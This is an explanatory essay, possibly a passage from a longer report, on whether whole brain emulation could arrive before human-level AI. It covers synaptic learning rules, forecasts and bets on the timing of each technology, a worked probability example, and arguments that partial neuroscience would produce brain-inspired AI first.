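The best-known rule for lasting changes in synapse strength depends on the order of spikes. If neuron A fires up to a few tens of milliseconds before neuron B, the synapse from A to B gets stronger, and if A fires just after B, it gets weaker. If Δ*t* is the time from A's spike to B's, a standard version of the rule changes the synapse's strength by *P* · e^(−Δ*t*/*T*) when Δ*t* is positive and by −*Q* · e^(Δ*t*/*T*) when it is negative. *P* and *Q* set the size of the change, and *T* sets how quickly the effect fades as the time between spikes grows.

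This rule fits only some experiments, because the effect also depends on how often the neurons fire and whether they fire in bursts. Modellers have proposed more elaborate rules that track groups of spikes or the calcium entering the cell. They can fit these rules to cells stimulated in a dish, but nobody knows whether the same rules hold in a brain during normal activity.

Learning a synapse's update rule is hard because the best imaging methods destroy the tissue. A researcher would want to see the same synapse in full molecular detail before and after the animal has an experience, but electron microscopy and expansion microscopy can capture it at only one moment. Light microscopes can image some synapses repeatedly in a living animal, but they miss most of the molecular detail and cover a tiny part of the brain.

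Lasting changes also depend on much more than spikes. Cells have to make new proteins, and sleep, stress, hormones and genes all affect the outcome. A person who takes a benzodiazepine, a common type of sedative, may hold a sensible conversation but remember little of it the next day. The drug disrupts memory formation much more than talking, which suggests that a model could reproduce fast behaviour roughly correctly and still get learning badly wrong.

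Errors in an update rule can also accumulate. If a rule made a synapse 0.1% too strong at each update, the synapse would be about 2.7 times as strong as it should be after a thousand updates. Real brains have processes that pull runaway synapses back into range, and a modeller would have to get those right too. An error in an update rule might take weeks of simulated life to show, so a tester would be less likely to notice it than an error in a cell's threshold, which is present from the first second.

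### Why not leave the synapses frozen?

A frozen emulation would avoid the problem by keeping every synapse as it was when the brain died. If everything else were right, it could hold a thought for as long as the activity of its neurons sustained it, but it would form no lasting memories. It would be worse off than many people with severe amnesia, who can still learn new physical skills.

A living brain's synapses keep changing. Some change within a fraction of a second, and slower changes may help keep the brain's activity stable, so an emulation with fixed synapses could end up in a state no living brain enters. Language models are useful even though their parameters normally stay fixed after training, but their developers trained them to work that way, with the earlier conversation available as text.

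Perhaps an operator could restart a frozen emulation every few minutes and give it notes on what it had done so far. That might work quite well for short, self-contained jobs. But the emulation would be a poor substitute for an employee who gets to know a client or learns a new method, so it would fall short of human level.

### Could machine learning fill the gaps?

Researchers may not have to measure every value. Structure and function are related, so software could learn the relationship from data on both, then use it to infer function where only structure is known. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend this as the way to scale up to larger brains, and there is some good evidence for it.

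Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network of about 45,000 neurons from the wiring of the fly's visual system. They didn't know the strength of the synapses or the properties of the cells, so they set those values by training the network to detect movement in video. The trained network reproduced response patterns that experimenters had found in real flies. For example, some cells responded most strongly to movement in a particular direction. When the researchers altered the wiring or the signs of the synapses, the network performed worse.

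This was easier in the fly's visual system than it would be elsewhere, partly because the system repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times, so the team could give all cells of one type the same values. The team also knew what the circuit was for. Nobody could write down the task for most of a human cortex, and training on human behaviour as a whole would bring back the problem of the diary, because many different networks could learn to behave in the same way. There is also less reason to call a model an emulation when more of it comes from training on results.

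Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) used the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in one zebrafish to predict how strongly different groups of cells respond to eye position. The predictions matched recordings from 20 other fish. This is encouraging because it means we can learn something about a whole species from one animal's map, but the study covered only a single well-understood reflex.

Models that ignore the wiring need a great deal of data. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 steps (14 seconds) ahead. They estimated that predicting 180 steps (about two minutes) ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Another team found that training a model first on two zebrafish didn't improve its predictions for a third, although that was only one attempt.

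There is less evidence from mammals. Holler and colleagues (2021) measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope. Larger synapses were reliably stronger, so a map could give better estimates of *w* than a single guess for the whole brain. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on recordings from the visual cortex of eight mice, then adapted it to predict how neurons in other mice would respond to unfamiliar videos. But their network doesn't use the wiring, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

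Nobody has yet mapped the wiring of a whole mammalian brain, let alone inferred the brain's working properties from its structure. Researchers could study how structure relates to function in flies or fish, but applying the results to people would assume that the relationship holds across very different nervous systems. The Allen Institute expects that even with vastly more computing power, scientists would have to infer what some human neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release. They could check those inferences against recordings from small patches of the brain, but not against the whole brain.

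Update rules are even harder to learn. Holler's team measured how a synapse's size relates to its strength at one moment. To learn how a synapse will change, software would need many examples of synapses before and after known experiences, across different cell types and chemical conditions. Researchers could collect some of these examples from lab-grown human neurons, which take one to three months to mature, or perhaps from molecular simulations. Either would be a large experimental programme, and no one yet knows whether it would take a million measurements or many billions.

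## How likely is emulation to come first once the dates are compared?

Nobody has a reliable method for predicting when either technology will arrive, but the published guesses are far enough apart that even large errors might not change the order. Most late-2026 forecasts for human-level AI fall between 2027 and 2040, while forecasts for a human brain emulation range from the 2040s to past the end of the century.

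### When might emulation arrive?

Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, could exist in three to eight years. If that works, Schons's optimistic guess is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The error bars allow for up to ten times the cost, ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human, which could delay the first human emulation until the late 2090s.

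Those tens of billions cover the whole emulation, yet the same essay puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion. The mouse figures are consistent, since the map costs less than the emulation. The two human figures seem to rest on different assumptions. Schons gets $100 billion by multiplying the cost of a mouse map by about 1,000, at today's prices for microscopes and storage. The tens of billions are an optimistic budget for a project that finishes in the 2040s, when equipment will presumably be cheaper. With a tenfold margin of error, the two figures are compatible anyway.

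The late-2040s date may also refer to something less than a working emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 memo, takes Schons's goal to be a generic brain with synapses that don't change. That may be unfair to Schons, who lists plasticity as a necessary part. But if the memo is right, an emulation that could learn would come even later.

Other estimates are mostly later. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, puts the median year for the technology's first availability at 2064, according to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI*. In October 2025 the 173 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019) gave November 2073, with a range from January 2042 to 2207. Metaculus ranges normally cover the middle half of the combined forecast, so these forecasters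 gave about a one-in-four chance of an emulation before 2042. Muir (2026), in the Allen Institute article *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, says only that human brain emulation might happen in our lifetime.

### When might human-level AI arrive?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is now near the fast end of the range of forecasts. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel argues that AI research consists largely of well-defined problems with measurable results, which models already handle very well in mathematics, and that automating it would produce many years of progress in one.

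Two weeks later Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario. They disagreed mainly about what would happen if AI took over AI research while the supply of chips and data stayed roughly fixed. The improved AI might use the same chips so much more efficiently that ten years of progress would take about six months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance in the next three years and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

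Erdil used to expect a much longer wait. In the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median date for US economic growth above 5% a year was 2055–2060, partly because AI was still bad at routine and physical tasks. Growth would probably pass 5% before machines could do all the work, so Erdil's forecast for full automation seems to have moved earlier by at least 15 years.

Some forecasts are earlier than Patel's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel as saying that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that within a year there could be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down. Between these two forecasts is that of about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, who in October 2026 expected the first general AI in November 2030.

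| Forecaster | What the date is for | Central date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Possibly 2027 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | First general AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 10–20% chance of an AI explosion within three years |
| Schons | First human emulation | Late 2040s, if all goes well | 20 to 50 years later |
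| Sandberg | Emulation technology available | 2064 | Not given |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Full human emulation | November 2073 | January 2042 to 2207 |

The AI rows use different thresholds, but Patel's and Erdil's are both stricter than doing nearly all the mental work people do, so on their views human-level AI should arrive no later than the dates shown.

The comparison most favorable to emulation uses Erdil's median estimate of 2040 for human-level AI and Schons's estimate of the late 2040s for emulation, which assumes that things go well. Even then, AI comes first by most of a decade. But Erdil's median leaves a 50% chance that AI arrives after 2040, so emulation could still come first if AI progress is slow and emulation research goes unusually well.

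### People and money

Schons says a few hundred researchers work on brain emulation worldwide. The 2026 memo puts the number at fewer than 500 and their funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. By comparison, Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were planning combined capital spending of up to $740 billion for the year.

Emulation's budget pays mostly for research, while the $740 billion pays for buildings and chips, many of which will serve existing customers. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that about a third of the computing power coming online this year is for OpenAI and Anthropic. But even if only a tenth of the $740 billion helped bring human-level AI closer, that would still be well over a thousand times emulation's budget.

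Emulation research is also short of people. The memo estimates that scanning one human brain in a year by expansion microscopy would take 1,000 to 2,000 full-time staff just to process the tissue, at least twice as many people as the whole field has now. Schons adds that much of the skill comes only from years of hands-on training, so a large grant couldn't provide it immediately.

The four companies could afford a first human brain map, since Schons's figure of $100 billion is about seven weeks of their planned spending. According to the memo, funding on the scale of AI's would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but anyone is unlikely to provide it before human-level AI arrives. Forecasts for emulation therefore depend partly on how much people choose to spend on it, which is currently almost nothing.

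### A worked example

Suppose each technology has some chance of arriving in each of five periods. The percentages below illustrate how much the spread of dates matters; they are not a forecast.

| Period | Emulation | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2035 | 0% | 80% | 35% |
| 2036–45 | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| 2046–55 | 20% | 4% | 15% |
| 2056–65 | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| Later or never | 55% | 2% | 15% |

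The columns roughly match the forecasts. Slow AI has a median around 2041, close to Erdil's, and fast AI has a median a little earlier than the Metaculus crowd's. The chance of emulation by the end of 2065 is 45%, so the median for emulation is slightly later than Sandberg's.

Emulation comes first if it arrives in one period and AI arrives in a later one. If both arrive in the same period, the table doesn't show which was earlier, so each gets half the probability. Treating the two dates as independent, the chance that emulation comes first is:

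*P* = Σᵢ *e*ᵢ · (*L*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ/2)

Here *e*ᵢ is the chance that emulation arrives in period *i*, *a*ᵢ is the chance that AI arrives in the same period, and *L*ᵢ is the chance that AI arrives in a later period. For emulation in 2036–45 and slow AI, *e* is 5%, *a* is 25% and *L* is 15 + 10 + 15 = 40%.

| Emulation arrives | Against fast AI | Against slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2036–45 | 5% × (8% + 6%) = 0.7% | 5% × (40% + 12.5%) = 2.625% |
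| 2046–55 | 20% × (4% + 2%) = 1.2% | 20% × (25% + 7.5%) = 6.5% |
| 2056–65 | 20% × (2% + 1%) = 0.6% | 20% × (15% + 5%) = 4% |
| Later or never | 55% × (0% + 1%) = 0.55% | 55% × (0% + 7.5%) = 4.125% |
| **Total** | **3.05%** | **17.25%** |

Emulation comes first in about 3% of cases if AI is fast and about 17% if AI is slow. Including the last row favors emulation, because that row covers futures in which neither technology ever arrives. Without it, the figures are 2.5% and about 13%.

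The AI column affects the totals much more than the emulation column does. If emulation's chance of arriving in 2036–45 were 15% instead of 5%, with the extra ten points coming from "later or never", the totals would rise only to about 4% and 22%. Anyone arguing that emulation will probably come first has to be optimistic about brain scanning and also believe that AI will be much slower than in the slow column.

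### Why the two dates aren't independent

Better AI speeds up brain research, as it already has with tracing and proofreading, so the example is clearly wrong to assume that the arrival dates of AI and emulation are independent.

The 2026 memo estimates how quickly a superintelligent AI could complete the remaining work on brain emulation. Working out how neurons behave and change would take 3 to 12 months, partly because lab-grown neurons need time to mature. Testing the method on mice would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 more. The steps mostly have to happen in order, so the total is 7 to 20 months even without serious setbacks. The memo's summary is more cautious and suggests several years.

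Even a very early emulation might therefore not come before human-level AI, since AI might have built it. This may be why the Metaculus forecasters gave a one-in-four chance of an emulation before 2042, but almost no chance of emulation being the first route to human-level intelligence. But they don't expect AI to build one as quickly as the memo suggests. On Aldred's (2024) question, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened*, 76 forecasters put the chance at 1% in November 2025. By October 2026 it was 4.5%, with 85 forecasters.

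The 17% is too high once help from AI is taken into account. Almost all of it comes from futures in which AI still hasn't reached human level by the end of 2045. In most of those futures AI is disappointing, so brain researchers would probably have weaker tools than in the others. If this delayed emulation by one ten-year period in those futures alone, the chance of emulation coming first would fall from 17% to about 12% with slow AI, and from 3% to about 2% with fast AI. The exception is a future in which AI becomes very good at analysing brain data but gets stuck on something else that people can do, because AI could then speed up emulation without reaching human level first.

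A shared shock, such as a war or a long depression, would also link the dates. If it delayed both by the same number of years, the order wouldn't change. But the table would overstate emulation's chances, because the shock would move more of the probability in both columns into "later or never", where half of the ties are counted as emulation coming first. Emulation would become more likely to come first only if something slowed AI much more than brain research.

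The weight to put on slow AI is a matter of judgment. One chance in four seems high after forecasts in the last two years underestimated AI progress, but many people in earlier decades overestimated it. With that weight, the probability that emulation comes first is about 7% using the independent figures and a little over 4% using the figures with the ten-year delay. The method can't support much more precision than "a few percent".

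### Two bets

Robin Hanson has bet on emulation at least twice. In the better-known bet, against Matthew Barnett, Hanson wins if brain emulations come before de novo AGI. In October 2024, the 71 forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question about the bet gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning. On the Epoch podcast, Barnett gave 2035–2040 as his median date for economic growth above 5%.

Hanson's earlier bet with Joshua Fox shows how hard it is to define the winner. Under the terms Hanson published, the bet is settled when machines with human-level general intelligence routinely control more computing power than biological humans do, counting human brains as computing power. It doesn't depend on which technology works first. If emulation-based machines control more computing power than the other machines at that point, Fox owes Hanson whatever $3,000 invested in funds like the S&P 500 on the day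 of the bet has grown to. Otherwise Hanson owes Fox the same amount. The bet is void if its terms no longer make much sense by then.

Under these terms Hanson could win even if emulation arrived second, as long as it was dominant by the time machines overtook people. To handle hybrids, he and Fox imagined a spectrum from a copy of the specific cell connections in one person's brain to the general algorithms found in AI journals at the time, and a machine counts for whichever end it is closer to. Brain-inspired AI that borrowed very heavily from a real brain might therefore count for Hanson, although it wouldn't be an emulation by the definition used here.

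Hanson took the bet because of how hard it is to rebuild complex systems, not because of his survey of AI experts. Very complex systems that have adapted to their surroundings, such as cities, languages and legal codes, are hard to rebuild from scratch, so people usually modify the old ones. The human mind is such a system, and the world economy has adapted to it in great detail. Hanson therefore expected machines that could inherit all that detail to have a large advantage.

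This is a good argument against writing a mind by hand, but language models have learned much of the detail from human writing, including the languages and legal codes on Hanson's list. They also fit into an economy where much of the work already happens in text and software. They missed whatever people never write down, though so far that has been less of an obstacle than Hanson's argument suggests.

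### What can 71 forecasters tell us?

The 3% figure is two years old, but later forecasts on similar questions are no more favorable to Hanson's view. In October 2025, 434 forecasters on Metaculus gave emulation a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. A year later, 92 forecasters gave "mind uploading" a 0.5% chance of coming before AGI, though uploading usually means copying a particular person, which is harder.

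The question with 434 forecasters has sensible terms. An older copy of its page, Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, requires the emulated human to be functioning, lasting and sane. The question resolves as ambiguous if neither technology exists before 2060, so forecasters can ignore scenarios in which both take longer. With a similar cutoff at the end of 2055, the worked example gives emulation about a 2% chance of coming first if AI develops quickly and 11% if it develops slowly. The forecasters give emulation a lower chance than either estimate.

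The 71 forecasters were volunteers on a forecasting site, not a random sample, and they probably know more about AI than about fixing and staining brain tissue. Their answers aren't independent, because the page displayed the crowd's 3% next to the box where each visitor entered a forecast. They also have little reason to distinguish carefully between 1% and 3%, since the question may not resolve for decades. We would need the results of hundreds of similar questions to check whether a crowd like this is accurate about such small probabilities.

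Metaculus combines forecasts using a weighted median, so a minority could think emulation quite likely without changing the result. But at least half of the forecasters, by weight, must have put Hanson's chance at about 3% or less. That is decent evidence that people who follow the subject think human-level AI is much more likely to come first, but much weaker evidence that the true chance is 3% rather than 1% or 8%.

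## Would partial knowledge of the brain produce AI before a full emulation?

Brain research could speed up AI progress as well as benefit from it. An emulation project would have to learn a great deal about how neurons compute and how synapses change long before it could run a whole human brain. AI developers could use those discoveries straight away. Generous funding for neuroscience might therefore bring human-level AI closer without changing which technology comes first.

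### The argument step by step

1. To emulate a human brain, researchers need many components, including a wiring map, models of every type of cell, the update rules by which synapses change, and the chemical signals that bypass the wiring.
2. Some components are much harder than others, so researchers will solve them at different times.
3. Some components would make AI more capable even without the rest.
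4. AI developers can use such a component as soon as it exists, and put their own software in place of whatever is missing. An emulation has to wait for the last component.
5. So if brain research leads to human-level machines at all, the first will probably be brain-inspired AI and not an emulation, even if neuroscience moves fast.

If a brain-inspired AI needs only some of the components that emulation needs, emulation can't become possible before the AI does. Suppose emulation needs *n* components, and researchers finish component *i* at time *T*ᵢ. Emulation becomes possible when the last component is finished, at max(*T*₁, …, *T*ₙ). The AI becomes possible when the last of the components it needs is finished, which can't be later because emulation needs all of those components too. Both become possible at the same time only if the last component finished is one that the AI also needs.

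For example, suppose emulation needs ten components, brain-inspired AI needs only three of them, and each of the ten is equally likely to come last. The AI then becomes possible before emulation 70% of the time and at the same time 30% of the time. If each component takes ten years on average, with a constant chance of success, the AI's three will be ready after an average of about 18 years and all ten after about 29. Making neuroscience five times faster would shrink the average gap from 11 years to about two, but the order would stay the same.

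This argument assumes that emulation requires everything the AI does. But according to Eth, brain-inspired AI requires more conceptual understanding of the brain than emulation does. If that understanding came very late, a team that copied the brain without understanding it could finish first, roughly as Hanson expected. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can copy a brain without first learning how it works.

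### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, made a version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He was considering whether people who worry about AI should promote emulation, since an emulated human might at least have human motives. One problem was that a push for emulation might produce brain-inspired AI before any emulations. The book calls this "technology coupling", where developing one technology tends to lead to another. Bostrom thought brain-inspired AI might be the least safe outcome, because engineers could build it by imitating pieces of the brain that they didn't understand.

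*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (Benson-Tilsen, 2026) develops the argument in much more detail. It defines a partial brain emulation broadly, as anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, even if it can't speak, think or learn. An accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count. Benson-Tilsen also uses the term for the methods and knowledge needed to build such an emulation.

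### Easy parts and hard parts

To show that the components won't all arrive together, Benson-Tilsen lists ten "difficulty spectra", or ways in which some parts of the brain are easier to emulate than others. Here are five of them, with an example from each end:

| What varies | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the brain | A fruit fly's, with 140,000 neurons | A human's, with 86 billion |
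| Access | The top millimetre or so of a mouse's cortex, where microscopes can film single cells | Deep structures, such as the hypothalamus |
| Uniformity | The cortex, where similar circuits repeat | The hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain many unlike circuits |
| Timescale | Spikes, which last about a thousandth of a second | Changes in synapses over days or weeks |
| Computing power | A neuron modelled as a single point | A neuron modelled as hundreds of compartments |

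Progress in one of these areas doesn't guarantee progress in the others. For example, faster microscopes could let researchers map the wiring of a whole mouse brain long before they know how its synapses change during learning.

Progress toward emulation could in principle be sudden. Benson-Tilsen imagines a project that spends 95% of its time building a scanner, gets no data until it switches the scanner on, and then learns everything at once. So far, though, progress has been gradual. Biologists mapped a worm's nervous system decades before a fly's, and they have good models of neural spikes but poor ones of lasting memory.

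Hanson called emulation an all-or-nothing technology, and it is for employers, who would have no use for a partly emulated worker. But an AI company might benefit a lot from half the knowledge needed to emulate one.

### What happens when training fills the gaps

An emulation project might use machine learning to replace the hardest components. A team that knew the wiring and electrical properties of a cortex but not its update rules could substitute an adjustable formula for the rules and train it until the model did well on memory tests.

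Benson-Tilsen argues that combining pieces of a brain with ordinary training makes the model more capable without making it much more human. Many formulas would pass the tests, but few would resemble what real synapses do. A model's usefulness is also much easier to score than its similarity to a human. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds, then become less like one as it learned in an inhuman way. The team would also have shown AI companies how to use the same method.

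Lappalainen's model of fly vision is a small working example of combining real wiring with trained parameter values. The researchers wanted to explain the fly, but the method doesn't require that aim.

Zanichelli and colleagues prefer to infer function from structure. Their model would be trained on data from real neurons, so there would be more reason to think it works as a brain does. But Benson-Tilsen notes that their main example, Holler's work on synapse size, recovers just one electrical property. The slower changes would still be missing, and training on results is the obvious way to replace them. A machine that got most of its intelligence from such training would count as brain-inspired AI, even if its builders meant to build an emulation.

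### Training a network on brain activity

Another approach doesn't need a wiring map. Gwern's *WBE and DRL* describes "brain imitation learning", an idea credited to an online commentator called starspawn0. Developers train an ordinary neural network on a task, and also train it to respond to things roughly as human brains do.

A network that learns to recognize pictures is normally trained on labels, such as "wolf". As with a language model, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the correct answer. Each label supplies little information, at most about 10 bits if there are 1,000 possible labels. Because the loss depends only on *p*, it also doesn't penalize mistaking a wolf for a snowplough more than mistaking it for a husky.

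Now suppose volunteers look at the same pictures in a brain scanner. Pictures that seem alike to people tend to produce similar patterns of activity, so researchers can calculate a distance *b* between the brain's responses to any two pictures. They can calculate a distance *d* between the network's internal responses to the same two pictures, and penalize the network when the distances disagree:

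*L* = −ln *p* + λ · Σ (*d* − *b*)²

The sum covers pairs of pictures, and λ sets how much the brain data counts compared with the label. With some invented numbers:

| Pair of pictures | Brain distance, *b* | Network distance before training | Network distance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and husky | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Wolf and snowplough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Sum of (*d* − *b*)² | | 0.32 | 0.02 |

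Before training, the network treats the wolf as more like the snowplough than like the husky. If it gives "wolf" a probability of 0.7 and λ is 0.5, its loss is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The brain data accounts for the 0.16, almost a third of the total. Training reduces the loss in the usual way, without anyone having to know why the brain groups wolves with huskies.

Gwern suggests several other versions. A network could learn from eye-tracking data which parts of a scene a driver looks at. It could also be trained to match brain recordings from one person after another, so that it learns what their brains have in common and can adapt quickly to someone new. The developer does not try to copy a particular person in any version.

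The essay collects early experiments from 2014 to 2019, including some that used EEG (electrical recordings from the scalp) to help networks classify music and images. Gwern was surprised that they worked at all. But they did not necessarily match the best methods, and Gwern suspected that a simpler approach with much more ordinary data would usually do as well. AI has since progressed in roughly that way, and brain imitation learning has stayed marginal.

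### A hundred brains in a scanner

In November 2026 Stanford University announced a project that could produce much more data of this kind. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging over five years from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each, and train an AI model on it. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford would not disclose the amount.

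Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments, each adding another area of mental life to a single model. In the first round, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. They do this in a powerful MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow to show where brain activity occurs, and separately under magnetic sensors, which show how the activity changes over time.

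The model won't be an emulation, because the scans don't show the wiring or firing of single neurons. It isn't meant to be a general AI either. The institute wants to advance neuroscience and medical care, and *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) emphasizes detecting and treating brain disorders. But recordings of people paying attention, remembering and describing what they see would suit brain imitation learning very well, and AI developers could try using them if they had access.

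The recordings probably would not add much to a leading model. Fourteen thousand hours is about 50 million seconds. If every second supplied one training example, Chinchilla's training text would still contain about 28,000 times as many tokens as the recordings would supply examples, though each example would contain many more measurements. The Transmitter also reports open questions about whether the project is feasible and how useful its model would be to science.

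### Paying to find the brain's algorithm

Some investors are betting that brain research will improve AI. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded the startup Flourish in 2025. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in April that the company was looking for money. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), citing Wired, reported that it had raised $500 million by June, about a fifth of it from Bezos.

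Flourish says a server-grade graphics chip uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that by more than a factor of ten. It is setting up a neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be a basic unit of processing in the cortex. Benson-Tilsen quotes one of Flourish's neuroscientists as wanting to collect data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain.

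Flourish has yet to show that this works, so for now the $500 million is evidence only of what investors hope neuroscience can deliver. SiliconANGLE reports that the company expects a breakthrough within five years and plans, in the nearer term, to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices. Continuous learning is one of the main things today's language models lack, so a brain-derived method for it could be very valuable.

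The Astera Institute, a research organization, is making a similar bet. Astera (2025) committed more than $600 million over ten years to a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, known for work on how the brain recognizes faces. Two months later, Astera's co-founder McCaleb (2026) announced in *Program Update* over $1 billion in resources over a decade for a brain-inspired AI programme. Dileep George, formerly of Google DeepMind, leads it. The two programmes will work together, and Astera says principles found in the brain "can guide the creation of AI world models", an AI's internal models of its surroundings.

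These sums are good evidence for the fourth step of the argument. Flourish raised more in one round than the whole field of emulation gets in many years. If a neuroscientist discovered how the cortex learns, well-funded teams would be ready to build that method into an AI without waiting for a complete map of a human brain.

### How much has neuroscience given AI so far?

Brain research influenced early neural networks. The first artificial neurons, in the 1940s, were drastically simplified versions of real ones. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed a network based on experimental findings about the visual cortex, and the convolutional networks that transformed image recognition in the 2010s are based on its design. In both cases, partial knowledge of the brain was useful to AI decades before anyone could emulate a brain.

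There are far fewer recent examples of neuroscience contributing to AI. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of work on machine translation. Backpropagation, the method that calculates how to adjust a network's parameters, does not seem to be how brains learn. AI has also helped neuroscience. In the 1990s, a theory of reinforcement learning from computer science helped explain why some dopamine-releasing neurons fire when a reward is better than expected. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) credits advances in AI with helping neuroscientists get better atlases, tools and models of the brain.

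Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI has taken little from neuroscience, but says this is because neuroscience hasn't progressed far enough to offer much. This may be true, but it makes the argument hard to test, because we would also see little transfer if details of the brain were not much use to AI.

George's earlier career offers some support for the brain-inspired approach. At the startup Vicarious, he used ideas from the brain to build a program that could solve text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. McCaleb says it needed about as little data as a human does. This was a success on a narrow task, but it didn't lead to anything that rivals a language model.

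### Does a wiring map show how a brain learns?

The third step says that some components of emulation are useful to AI on their own, but maps of the brain's wiring may not be among them. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that a map of the cortex mostly shows the equivalent of a trained model's parameters and gives only indirect information about the learning algorithm that produced them. AI developers would much rather have the algorithm, because language models are already very good at applying what people know, and developers want a better way to work out new things.

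Existing maps fit this view. Researchers have already mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and Byrnes estimates that there are probably hundreds of thousands of papers on the structure of the cortex, so another map would add little. In a discussion with Byrnes under the 2026 essay, even Benson-Tilsen accepts that the lack of results from the mouse data is some evidence that maps alone don't help AI much, if the data are good enough.

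Byrnes thinks maps would be far more useful for the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain the circuits behind innate drives such as hunger and, probably, compassion. He estimates that these regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that researchers carefully characterize about ten more each year. At that rate, characterizing 3,000 groups would take 300 years. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne also want maps of these regions, because the maps might suggest how to design rewards that give AI systems desirable motives.

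AI might require less knowledge of the brain than emulation would. Byrnes considers the cortex easier to understand than the hypothalamus and brainstem. An AI company might need only the cortex's learning algorithm and could design the machine's goals itself. To behave like a human, an emulation would also need the drives that the hypothalamus and brainstem produce.

On the other hand, if maps reveal little about learning, researchers could collect them for years without helping AI. The best case for emulation is that complete human maps are already in storage when someone works out how the brain learns. Byrnes thinks brain-inspired AI would still come first, with emulation at best narrowly behind, and he gives several reasons why emulation might take years longer. Brain algorithms may run best on chips in a form quite unlike neurons, in which case someone would have to translate a person's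 memories into a new format. AI developers could use artificial substitutes for parts of the brain that nobody understood yet. An emulation might also need data that the map doesn't contain, and an adult brain might adapt badly to life without its usual body.

The maps are also unlikely to be ready soon. In 2023 Byrnes had a "vague impression" that maps of whole human brains might be possible in the 2030s if all went well. In the 2026 discussion, Byrnes suggested a date of about 2040, or 2050 or later if money was short or the technology proved difficult.

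### Could a project copy without understanding?

The argument would fail if a team could copy a brain without learning anything useful about it. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this is possible in principle. A team would need to understand only physics if it had a scanner that recorded every atom in a brain and a computer that could simulate them all. But nobody has either machine, and every realistic plan saves effort by leaving out some of the detail.

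A team can safely leave a detail out of a brain emulation only if it knows that the detail doesn't matter. A modeller who replaces a neuron's chemistry with a simple equation makes a claim about what the chemistry does. Byrnes makes a similar point with the 1972 video game Pong, which even the fastest modern computer can't run in real time by simulating the individual transistors in a chip. But anyone who understands the game's logic can write a version that runs on almost any computer.

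The comparison is a bit unfair to emulation, since no one proposes to simulate a brain in that much detail. Simulations of 86 billion simple neurons already exist, and a team could perhaps find the right level of detail without a theory of intelligence, by trial and error, adding detail until a mouse emulation behaved like a mouse. Complete data also doesn't automatically produce understanding. A commenter on the 2026 essay pointed out that AI developers can already see every activation inside a language model and still don't understand how it works well enough to have a theory of intelligence.

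But AI developers may not need the understanding either. Benson-Tilsen suggests that while an emulation team moved on from a mouse to a human, someone else could take the mouse emulation, enlarge its cortex many times and train the result as an AI. Nobody knows whether this would work. The enlarged cortex might learn nothing useful, or might need far more computing power than an ordinary network of the same ability. Still, in Schons's plan for human emulation, a mouse emulation comes at least a decade before a human one, which would leave plenty of time to try.

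A frozen emulation would avoid the problem, because a team could build one without discovering any update rules. But it wouldn't be human-level. Benson-Tilsen guesses that one that stayed accurate for a minute would be about as useful as a modern language model.

### Could the results stay secret?

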